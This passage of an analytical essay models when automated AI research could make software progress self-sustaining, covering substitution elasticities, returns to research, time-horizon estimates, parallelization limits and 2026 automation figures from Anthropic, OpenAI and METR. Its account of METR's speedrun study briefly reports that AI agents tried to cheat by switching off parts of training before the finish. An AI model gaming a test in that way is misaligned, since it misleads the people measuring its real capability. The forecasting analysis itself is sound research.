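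Davidson's range for $\sigma_E$, roughly 0.83 to 1, rests largely on his judgement that a limit below 10 is implausible, given how much unlimited researchers could optimize. That judgement requires $\sigma_E$ to be above about 0.77 with equal weights, or above about 0.85 with a compute weight of two thirds. A reader who finds a limit of five or six plausible has no reason to accept either threshold.

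He also argues that the values of $\sigma_E$ within his range give similar results until AI labour has grown by several factors of ten. His formula only partly supports this. A hundredfold increase in labour speeds up progress 10-fold if $\sigma_E$ is 1 and 6-fold if it is 0.83, but a thousandfold increase speeds it up 32-fold and 10-fold respectively. His final estimate in the Forethought essay is a 10–40% chance that, despite the bottleneck, better software could multiply effective training compute (computing power times software efficiency) by at least 100,000 within a year on existing hardware.

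Chips also impose delays that extra researchers can't remove. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that training each new generation of models could take months, but argues that better algorithms have historically made training runs more efficient and might keep shortening them. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives 0.5 to 2 as a reasonable range for the returns to software research after allowing for limits on experiment compute. This range leaves open whether automated research would keep accelerating.

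### Asking research managers

The earlier experiment with randomly chosen teams would also measure $\sigma_E$ if the company varied the teams' experiment compute as well as their labour. Cunningham and colleagues recommend this but note that it is expensive, though it would cost less with AI labour than with additional people. A company could spend even less by asking its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

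The answers would help to estimate $w$, but would be of little use for estimating $\sigma_E$. With $w$ at one third, doubling research effort raises $Z$ by 20% if $\sigma_E$ is 0.5, by 26% if it is 1, and by 30% if it is 2.58, and no manager can guess precisely enough to tell these apart. A hundredfold increase would raise $Z$ by factors of 1.5, 4.6 and 20, so even rough answers to a question about a hundred times as many researchers would distinguish the three cases. But managers have no experience of such an increase, which is a reason to prefer the experiment with AI labour, since a company could supply that much of it.

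## The automated share at which software progress sustains itself

AI labour can outweigh human labour in a laboratory even while progress there is slowing down. The marginal test compares the two inputs at one moment, whereas self-sustaining acceleration requires each software improvement to bring the next one sooner, without new chips or staff.

Under Cobb-Douglas the condition takes two lines to derive, if experiment compute is left aside for now. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, so that AI labour on a fixed stock of chips is proportional to $A$. With the number of people also fixed, research effort is proportional to $A^f$, and the growth rate of software becomes

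$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \text{constant} \times A^{f\lambda-\beta}$$

Growth speeds up as $A$ rises if the exponent is positive. The returns to software research, $r$, equal $\lambda/\beta$, so the condition is

$$f \times r > 1$$

Suppose $r$ is 1.89 and researchers never duplicate each other's work ($\lambda = 1$). If $f$ is 50%, each doubling of efficiency takes 2% longer than the one before. If $f$ is 80%, each doubling takes 17% less time. Infinitely many doublings would then take less than six times as long as the first, so the formula gives infinite efficiency in finite time, and it must stop being accurate before that.

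The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is therefore an automated share of $1/r$, which equals the marginal test's 50% only if $r$ is 2. If $r$ is above 2, acceleration can become self-sustaining while people are still the main input. If $r$ is between 1 and 2, AI becomes the main input first, and if $r$ is below 1, even full automation doesn't make acceleration self-sustaining.

### Estimates of the returns to software research

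Researchers estimate $r$ from historical growth rates. If software and research effort both grew at steady rates, $r$ is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli lists the published estimates. The one for language models and the higher of the two for computer vision come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

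| Field | Estimate of r | Range | Automated share needed | Share needed across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | none is enough | 89% to none |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 83% | 28% to none |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 79% | 48% to none |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 53% | 31% to 93% |

Forethought's report on automated AI research gives a range of 1 to 4, which puts the threshold between 25% and 100%. Language models are the most relevant field, and theirs is the only range in the table that is entirely above 1. But that range still puts the threshold between 31% and 93%, and laboratories at those two levels of automation would be very different.

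The ranges also don't account for uncertainty about what the estimates measure. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most software progress might come from better data, and many of the measured gains might come from a few algorithmic changes that help more at larger training scales. A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips could not rely on repeating gains that required ever larger training runs.

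The usual estimates of $r$ treat all past software progress as something that more research effort could have produced by itself. One study in Tadepalli's calibration shows how much this assumption could matter. It retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. That remaining factor amounts to 0.09 log points a year, and dividing it by the growth of research staff (0.86) gives an $r$ of about 0.1. This is probably too pessimistic, since large training runs already exist and a laboratory could keep improving models at today's scale. Epoch AI also considers some of the estimates behind earlier analyses overly conservative.

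### Feedback through hardware and the wider economy

Davidson and colleagues include research on chips and in the rest of the economy in the feedback loop. Growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate keeps rising, if the technological feedback between sectors and the economic feedback from higher output together overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Their thresholds depend heavily on which research AI automates:

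| Where AI automates research | Automated share needed |
|---|---|
| All sectors | 13% |
| Software and hardware | 17% |
| Hardware alone | 20% |
| Software, with 5% automation elsewhere | 66% |
| Software alone | about 100% |

A simplified version of the explosion condition helps to explain these figures. Suppose AI labour rises by 1%. Research effort in software then rises by $f_S$ percent, where $f_S$ is the automated share of software research, and in the long run software efficiency rises by $f_S r_S$ percent. The same happens in hardware with $f_H r_H$. Better software and better chips both supply more AI labour, so the loop amplifies itself if

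$$f_S r_S + f_H r_H > 1$$

A threshold of about 100% for software alone implies an $r_S$ of about 1, and a threshold of 20% for hardware alone implies an $r_H$ of about 5. These sum to about 6, so the threshold for software and hardware together is about one sixth, or 17%. The 13% threshold for all sectors implies that the rest of the economy adds about 1.7. These values also reproduce the remaining threshold of 66% of software research and 5% of everything else, which contribute 0.66 and 0.33, for a total of about 1.

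Hardware has such a large effect because, on these figures, a doubling of cumulative research effort has produced about five doublings in chip performance but only one in software. A doubling in either raises the supply of AI labour for every kind of research. By this reckoning, a laboratory that automated a fifth of chip design would strengthen the feedback loop as much as one that automated all of its software research.

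The benefit would take much longer to appear, however, because companies must first manufacture the better chips. The condition determines whether growth eventually explodes, but not how soon. The hardware thresholds also apply to a broader loop than self-sustaining software acceleration, which by definition involves no new hardware.

In a simulation, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, with 5% automation in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. The 5% matters because software alone brings the sum to about 1, the threshold for a singularity, and automation elsewhere raises it to about 1.3, mostly through hardware.

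### Why a fixed share is not enough

All of these thresholds assume that σ is 1. If σ is lower, AI's elasticity (η) replaces $f$ in the condition, and η shrinks as AI labour becomes more plentiful. If σ is 0.61 and AI labour is 100 times human labour, the automated share needed under the estimate of 1.89 for language models rises from 53% to 87%.

Even an automated share of 87% sustains software progress only for a while. Suppose a laboratory stays at 87% and its software improves until AI labour is 1,000 times human labour. Its η falls from 53% to about 20%, and the product of η and $r$ falls from 1 to about 0.4. The laboratory's own progress has raised the threshold to 94%, so its share is now too low. Any fixed share below 100% eventually becomes too low, because the human tasks limit research effort and ideas keep getting harder to find.

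Davidson and colleagues' remedy is for automation to keep pace with the supply of AI labour. In the CES formula for η, the ratio of human-only to automated tasks pulls against the ratio of AI labour to human labour. For η not to fall, the two have to change at matching speeds:

$$-\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{1-f}{f} \;\geq\; (1-\sigma)\,\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{C}{L}$$

So the ratio of human-only to automated tasks must fall at least $(1-\sigma)$ times as fast as AI labour per person grows. At the growth test's growth rates, AI labour per person rises by 1.25 log points a year. With σ at 0.61, the ratio must fall by at least 0.39 × 1.25 = 0.49 log points a year, or about 39%.

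In the laboratory that starts at 87%, humans do about 13 of every 100 tasks. To keep its η at 53%, it must reduce that number to about nine after one year, between five and six after two years, and three or four after three. That may be feasible if AI is improving at everything, but it is much less plausible if the last few tasks remain with humans because they are of a different kind, such as deciding what the laboratory should work on.

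The 39% figure includes the effect of new chips and new staff. If both stopped growing and efficiency kept improving at 0.92 log points a year, the required fall would be 30%. In an accelerating laboratory, the required fall would increase each year, because AI labour would grow faster and human tasks would have to disappear faster too. The requirement is constant relative to growth in AI labour per person, since each tenfold increase must cut the ratio by a factor of about 2.5.

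### Two conditions on speed

This remedy is stricter than it needs to be. Automating a task raises research effort directly, by letting people concentrate on fewer tasks, and a condition that only keeps η from falling ignores that gain. Tadepalli counts it, by letting both the efficiency of AI researchers ($e$) and the automated share depend on the level of software:

$$e = c\,A^{\epsilon}, \qquad 1-f = A^{-\mu}$$

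A 1% improvement in software raises efficiency by ε percent and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ percent. The share never quite reaches zero, so research is never fully automated. With chips and staff fixed, Tadepalli proves that progress keeps accelerating if and only if two returns both exceed 1:

$$r_E = \frac{\lambda\epsilon}{\beta} > 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta} > 1$$

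The efficiency returns, $r_E$, are the number of times AI labour doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. The capability returns, $r_C$, are the number of times the ceiling set by the human tasks doubles for the same increase in effort. Research effort cannot exceed the total supply of labour or the ceiling, so in the long run it grows only as fast as the slower-growing of the two.

Neither condition depends on the automated share $f$. A laboratory that has automated 20% of its tasks can meet both if its AI keeps learning new tasks quickly enough, while a laboratory at 95% fails if the last 5% are never automated. Under Cobb-Douglas, a laboratory could look for a threshold share, but when tasks are complements, it has to look at how fast the share is rising.

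When the two models are combined, with little human work left and chips and staff fixed, the condition for η not to fall is that $r_C$ is at least as large as $r_E$. If $r_C$ is smaller, AI's elasticity eventually drops to zero, but progress still accelerates as long as $r_C$ exceeds 1, because automation keeps raising the ceiling. In that case, 1% more AI labour adds almost nothing and 1% more human labour adds almost 1%. AI therefore fails the marginal test, and human labour remains the scarcest input, even as software progress accelerates.

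### Inferring automation from the length of tasks

Estimating $r_C$ requires knowing how fast the human-only share is shrinking. There is no public list of AI research tasks to measure this from, so Tadepalli infers it from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

The inference assumes that a task's difficulty depends only on its length, so a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. It also weights tasks by their length, which makes the automated share the fraction of all working hours spent on tasks shorter than the horizon.

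Among the tasks METR has timed with human experts, those longer than four hours account for about 74% of the total hours, and those longer than eight account for 37%. If AI research had the same mix, doubling AI's time horizon from four to eight hours would raise the automated share $f$ from 26% to 63%.

To extend this beyond the longest tasks, Tadepalli assumes that their lengths follow a Pareto distribution, in which every doubling of the horizon $h$ removes the same fraction of the remaining human work:

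$$1-f \propto h^{-k}$$

The estimate of $k$ is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days, which is growth of 1.93 log points a year. Part of that growth came from larger training runs and would stop if the number of chips were fixed. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. Multiplying 1.31, 1.93 and 0.46 gives 1.16 log points, so software progress alone would remove almost 70% of the remaining human work each year.

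That speed is far above the 30% or 39% in the previous calculation, but it rests on little data. The estimate of $k$ comes from the 15 timed tasks that take people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers $k$ to 0.52. Real research projects last months, so most of the range the estimate has to cover lies beyond the data.

Task length is also a doubtful measure of difficulty in research. An experienced researcher might need only ten minutes to decide that a project is not worth continuing, and the method implies that AI took over such decisions years ago. METR points out that its tasks are scored automatically, have a clear scope and need little outside context. The method is probably a fair guide to well-defined engineering work but a poor one to the judgements that people expect to be automated last.

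### What the simulation found

With these inputs, $r_C$ is 3.45. Tadepalli calculates $r_E$ by dividing the growth of efficiency (0.92) by the growth of research staff (0.86), which gives 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research effort therefore raises the ceiling 11-fold but makes AI only 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed for progress to sustain itself. Cutting $r_E$ by about 6% would stop the acceleration.

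Both conditions hold at these central values, but all six inputs are uncertain. Tadepalli drew them at random 200,000 times from ranges meant to span the published evidence:

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the chance of a software-driven explosion. The share depends on how wide the chosen ranges are, and the data cover past AI development, when computing power and staff were both growing.

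The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is more robust. The return to efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of draws, and the comparison does not depend on whether either return is above 1. In the other 20%, AI's elasticity would eventually fall to zero. The figures in the table imply that progress accelerates despite this in at least one draw in twenty, which is the odd case described above.

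Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while learning σ would remove only 2%. Although σ moved the marginal test's threshold by tens of percentage points, it matters little here because it affects only the capability returns, which exceed the required level by a comfortable margin. Even at a σ of 0, the hardest case, $r_C$ would be about 1.35 with the other inputs at their central values. Efficiency returns have no such margin. Among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, none satisfied both conditions, compared with 85% among the fifth with the fastest.

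The choice of growth rates affects $r_E$ as much as the statistical error does. Using only the GPQA Diamond estimate of efficiency growth would give 1.36. Dividing by the growth rate of research and engineering staff across the whole sector, which is only about 23% a year, would give more than 4. Counting experiment compute among the research inputs would lower $r_E$ to 0.8, and the efficiency condition would then fail at its central value.

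### The missing experiments

Tadepalli acknowledges that a shortage of experiment compute, which the model leaves out, could prevent the acceleration.

If total research input is a Cobb-Douglas function of research effort and experiment compute, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

$$w \times f \times r > 1$$

where $w$ is labour's weight. With $w$ at one third, $r$ has to exceed 3 even at full automation. Only the very top of the range for language models, 3.21, gets there, and it requires an automated share of 93%.

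Estimates of $r$ based on staff alone attribute to people some progress that extra experiments helped to produce, so simply dividing a published $r$ by three would be wrong. Ho and Whitfill correct for this, putting software progress at about 1.1 log points a year, growth in research compute at 1.3 and growth in staff at 0.85. With weights of two thirds on compute and one third on labour, inputs grew by about 1.15, so $r$ is 0.96. If the stock of chips is fixed, only labour can grow, and the effective return drops to 0.32.

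If more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, they must have done so in the past too, and the estimate has to include that effect as growth in inputs. With the same figures, this lowers $r$ to 0.58, all of which applies at full automation. That is nearly twice 0.32 but still well below 1.

These calculations set $\sigma_E$ to 1. If it is lower and the compute needed per experiment does not fall, acceleration must end whatever $r$ is. If it is higher, labour's weight rises towards 1 and the simpler condition applies again. Of the two main estimates in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, one is above 1 and the other is below. The simulation's 49% therefore accounts for disagreement about efficiency and capability but not about $\sigma_E$, which may be the bigger disagreement.

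Tadepalli also leaves out AI that chooses research directions better than the best people. The model counts better choices only as higher efficiency on that task, although some forecasters expect them to drive most of an explosion. This omission has the opposite effect, biasing the model against an explosion.

### Weak links in the wider economy

Jones and Tonetti find that growth accelerates much more slowly in a similar kind of model. In theirs, machines gradually take over tasks in producing both goods and ideas, at a rate based on their history of US automation. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation was fastest, incomes become infinite, but not until around 2060. Growth explodes only when the last weak links, the tasks that hold back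 output, are automated. Charles Jones likewise argues that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of these weak links.

The disagreement with Tadepalli comes from the speed of automation and has little to do with σ, which is 0.5 in one model and 0.61 in the other. Jones and Tonetti estimate that private business automated 1.7% of its remaining human tasks a year, while the time-horizon method implies almost 70% a year for software progress. An AI laboratory is also easier to automate than an economy. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may stay human for decades include rewiring a renovated building and comforting a patient with dementia, and AI research involves neither. The slow forecast is therefore weak evidence against rapid acceleration inside a laboratory, though it is a good reason to doubt that the rest of the economy would keep up.

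The January 2026 draft of Jones and Tonetti's model gives another example of growth accelerating without AI inputs outweighing human ones. In its baseline case, the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Machines' share of income settles at about 37%, so people remain the more important input by the marginal test, yet growth still explodes. In a second case, 3% of tasks can never be automated, and growth eventually falls back to the 0.5% a year at which people improve. The two paths look the same for the first 75 years, and such paths would be hard to tell apart early on even if the exact figures were different.

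A few permanently human tasks would rule out self-sustaining acceleration in a laboratory too, but progress could still be so fast that the company would hardly notice that the formal condition had failed. If 5% of research tasks stayed human and σ were 0.5, unlimited AI labour could raise research effort 400-fold. With $\lambda$ at 0.7, software would at first improve about 66 times as fast as before. Growth would then slow as ideas became harder to find, but if β were 1, it would not return to its old rate until software was 66 times as efficient.

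### Limits to working in parallel

In all of these models, a laboratory can put any number of researchers to use at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this assumption implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds.

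Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort a laboratory can absorb:

$$\text{effective research effort} = \min(\text{research effort},\ \text{parallelization technology})$$

Parallelization technology is anything that helps divide work among researchers and recombine the results. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are an example. If this technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual results hold. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows, but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once rather than continually.

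Given this limit, an estimate of $r$ above 1 no longer establishes that progress would accelerate on fixed inputs, though an estimate below 1, like the one for chess, still rules it out. The limit in effect adds a third condition to Tadepalli's two, and nobody has an estimate for it.

Some of the limit comes from the experiments. A training run contains steps that must wait for earlier steps, and more chips allow more runs in parallel without making any of them shorter. A laboratory also couldn't avoid this sequence by testing every possible model at once, because a model with 10 trillion parameters would have $2^{10\ \text{trillion}}$ possible versions even if each parameter were a single bit.

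The rest comes from coordination. A million AI researchers have to find plans that do not overlap, learn from each other's results and combine their work. They have advantages over people here, since a new copy can start with everything its predecessor knew. Trammell expects a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together, but that would not remove the limit. Copies of one model also tend to share blind spots. In Trammell's comparison, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

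Trammell still thinks a technological explosion is likely once research is automated. AI researchers could become more intelligent as well as more numerous, and developers might eventually make them more varied than any human team. The argument applies mainly to models in which the acceleration comes from the sheer number of researchers, which includes nearly all of those above.

A laboratory could start to measure the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time. At some group size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work. It is harder to separate that effect from the problem running out of easy improvements, since both look like diminishing returns. Trammell suggests watching how the useful group size changes as the laboratory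 invests in better coordination tools.

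## Where measured automation stood in 2026

In 2026 AI companies began to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. This figure closely resembles the automated share, $f$ in the formulas, but the same post would support any value of $f$ from zero to more than 90%, depending on how one counts supervised work.

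### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. The levels that matter most here are AL3 and AL4, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

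Anthropic took its evidence from internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Anthropic's models rated the 378 kinds of task that Tadepalli describes, each weighted by staff time. In February 2026, less than 1% of the work was at AL4. By August, 26% was at AL4 and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5, which requires an AI system to find a problem, decide what to do about it, then build, test and deploy the solution.

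Using Claude to rate Claude's work is a weakness. Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If Claude overrated the work equally in both months, that alone could not explain the rise from 1% to 26%. However, the scale has discrete levels, which can exaggerate a trend. If Claude could almost complete many tasks from a single prompt in February, a modest improvement would have moved all of them from AL3 to AL4 by August.

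At face value, the work that Claude does not lead shrank by about a quarter in six months. At that rate it would shrink by about 44% in a year, less than the almost 70% that the time-horizon method implied for software progress alone.

### From 26% to an automated share

A task counts towards $f$ only if AI can do it without a human. At AL4 a person still supervises, so on a strict reading only AL5 counts and Anthropic's $f$ in August was zero. That value understates AI's contribution, because the task model assigns each task either to AI or to people, whereas AI and people share most of Anthropic's tasks.

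One fix is to split the tasks further, counting supervision as a human task and the rest as an automated one. Suppose AI does nine tenths of the work on tasks it leads (AL4, 26% of the work) and half on tasks where it collaborates (AL3, about 64%). Then $f$ would be about 55%. If the fractions were three quarters and one fifth, $f$ would be about 32%. These fractions are invented, because Anthropic has not published any, but whether AI passes the marginal test under Cobb-Douglas depends on which are used.

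Weighting tasks by staff time can also make the index understate automation. If Claude takes over a task so completely that people hardly spend time on it, the task's weight falls towards zero. Anthropic could avoid this by keeping the weights from before automation began. The index also measures what AI does, whereas $f$ depends on what AI can do, so a company that keeps people on some tasks out of caution or habit has a higher $f$ than its records indicate.

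The share of code that AI writes is an even less direct measure of $f$. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. But coding is only part of research, and somebody still has to decide what each program should do and check that it does.

HotHardware also reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If AI wrote 80% of that code, the engineer's own code was still 1.6 times the daily total in 2024. AI's share would have to exceed 87.5% before engineers were writing less code than in 2024. The two figures are therefore consistent with AI adding a lot of code without reducing the amount people write, and an eightfold rise in code does not imply a similar rise in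 research.

Later developments at Anthropic are better evidence about σ than about $f$. As Claude wrote more code, human review became the constraint, which The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* connects with Amdahl's law. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found the same constraint across the company. By August, AI agents worked six hours interactively for every hour that employees worked, and even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

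One would expect this backlog if σ were well below 1, at least in the short run. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and hiring managers began to give more weight to autonomy and judgement. Both adaptations should ease the shortage of human attention over time. Wilmers and colleagues use Anthropic's own data and describe one company, which had unusually strong reasons to reorganise around its product.

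### How far agents get on their own

In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI reported that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

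Help Net Security reported, from the same account, that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. That count excludes failed tasks, so the share that agents completed alone must be even lower when measured against all attempts.

That matters for the time-horizon method, which treats every task shorter than the horizon as automated. In METR's sample, tasks of four to eight hours account for 37% of working hours. If OpenAI's experience carried over to METR's tasks, counting only those that agents finish alone would add less than half of those 37 percentage points to $f$.

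Other evidence on which parts of research AI can do is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues collect results from the documents that companies publish with new models. In these results, AI generally beats people who get 8 to 40 hours on optimization problems, but it solves few complex debugging problems. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers on decisions about AI research 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

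METR has compared people and AI on a real example of software progress, the NanoGPT speedrun (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). In this public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Between May 2024 and the time of the study, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, a 33-fold speed-up.

METR first estimated how much human work each 1% speed-up had taken. It interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record. Both methods gave about 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

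The $250,000 figure for total human effort shows how uncertain these estimates are. A 33-fold speed-up is about 350 successive 1% improvements, so each would have cost roughly $700 on average. Either early improvements were much cheaper than recent ones, as expected if ideas get harder to find, or one of the estimates is off by a factor of three.

METR then had AI agents start from record 78, set in March 2026, and work alone with up to $10,000 per run for chips and models. For each model it calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. AI is cheaper only below that budget. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

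GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, because their apparent gains were noise. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At the human cost of $2,500 per 1%, the full $10,000 would have bought about 4%. The maintainer of the speedrun thought that about 70% of the AI ideas could go into the project, but described most of them as parameter tweaking. The models also tried to cheat several times, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

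The CES function predicts no progress without human labour. The AI agents roughly matched this prediction, making only a little progress before running out of ideas after a few thousand dollars of spending. They presumably made some progress because people had already chosen the goal, fixed the scoring and supplied 78 records to build on.

The study leaves out researchers using AI as a tool, which is the ordinary case. METR has found before that people with AI sometimes do worse than people without it, though in principle a sensible researcher with AI should do at least as well as either alone. The study is good evidence that autonomous AI contributed very little to this kind of progress up to early 2026. It is weak evidence about the end of the year, because it stops at Opus 4.8 and several stronger models have appeared since.

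### What one more point of capability is worth

Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much research effort would have to rise with each improvement in AI for progress to sustain itself. They measure improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. One point is a small improvement, about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

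Their condition multiplies three numbers, which together describe one trip round the feedback loop:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effort gained per ECI point} \times \text{ECI points gained from software} > 1$$

They use 1 for the return to research, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the last number, which is how many ECI points a model gains when its training compute rises by one log point, or about 2.7-fold. They assume that better algorithms help as much as more compute. The effort gained per point must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

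To see what has actually happened, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time nobody had shown conclusively that AI made engineers any faster. In the document that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is

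$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or 9% per point. Under these assumptions each gain in software leads to a further gain about 56% as large, then one about 32% as large, and so on. The feedback would eventually turn any improvement into about 2.3 times the original, but it would not keep progress accelerating.

Neither number is solid. In a note for METR, two of the team call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". Small changes in the inputs matter a lot:

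| Assumption | Needed per ECI point | Estimated per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Main calibration | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Labour is a third of research input | 15% | 3% |
| Productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times | 15% | 2–4% |

The second row uses the highest published estimate of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues cite, which reverses the conclusion. The third row accounts for experiment compute. The last row uses figures from METR's survey of technical workers, who reported much smaller gains than Anthropic's staff did. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the lower estimates deserve more weight than the main one.

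The more serious objection is that 9% is an average over more than a year, while the condition concerns the next ECI point. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. By October 2026, Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. If the two models were less than about five ECI points apart, productivity rose by more than 15% per point.

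Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. They came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little thought, and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

### Where 26% would fall

Since 26% is not $f$, comparing it with the thresholds is only an illustration, but it shows which conclusions would hold if the index were about right. Most of the earlier thresholds are based on AI labour being 100 times human labour. Anthropic's ratio of 6 agent hours to each employee hour suggests a much lower figure, if an agent's hour is worth about as much as a person's and background agents add little.

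| Test | σ = 1, ratio 100 | σ = 1, ratio 6 | σ = 0.5, ratio 100 | σ = 0.5, ratio 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 50% | 50% | 91% | 71% |
| Growth | 29% | 29% | 86% | 61% |
| Doubling | 9% | 15% | 29% | 30% |

At 26%, AI fails the marginal test in every column, by a wide margin if σ is 0.5. It passes the doubling test under Cobb-Douglas, narrowly fails it if σ is 0.5, and would narrowly pass with Tadepalli's σ of 0.61 and a ratio of 100. The result of the Cobb-Douglas growth test is uncertain, because the uncertainty about growth rates moves its threshold by more than the three points that separate it from 26%. If growth from newly automated tasks is credited to AI, a rise of 25 points in six months would easily be enough to pass.

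The ratio of 6 is also doubtful. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If they ran day and night, they would work as many hours as 126,000 people on a 40-hour week. That suggests a ratio well above 6 for a company with a few thousand employees, though hours of agent time don't measure how much of the work was good.

### A pace that may have doubled

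If AI labour had become so important, Anthropic's models should have been improving faster. Anthropic did not claim a doubling in September, when it published the 26% figure. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more. The document for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7 times.

METR followed on November 5 with an outside assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to internal data and staff from mid-August to late October. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the rate of improvement rose 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

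METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but warned that this number was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped researchers and seldom contributed on its own, which fits an index with a lot of work at AL3 and none at AL5.

Much of the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 comes from which models are counted. METR included models that Anthropic had finished but not released, three of which completed training between July and October. Someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and the old rate of progress otherwise. Research also takes time to show up in a finished model, so work that Claude led in August might not affect benchmark scores until late in the year.

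METR more strongly criticized an earlier document, Anthropic's public risk report from August, saying that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much. He promised a separate analysis from Anthropic in the following weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

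METR's figure warrants caution. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, where AI tends to improve fastest, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than they should have to.

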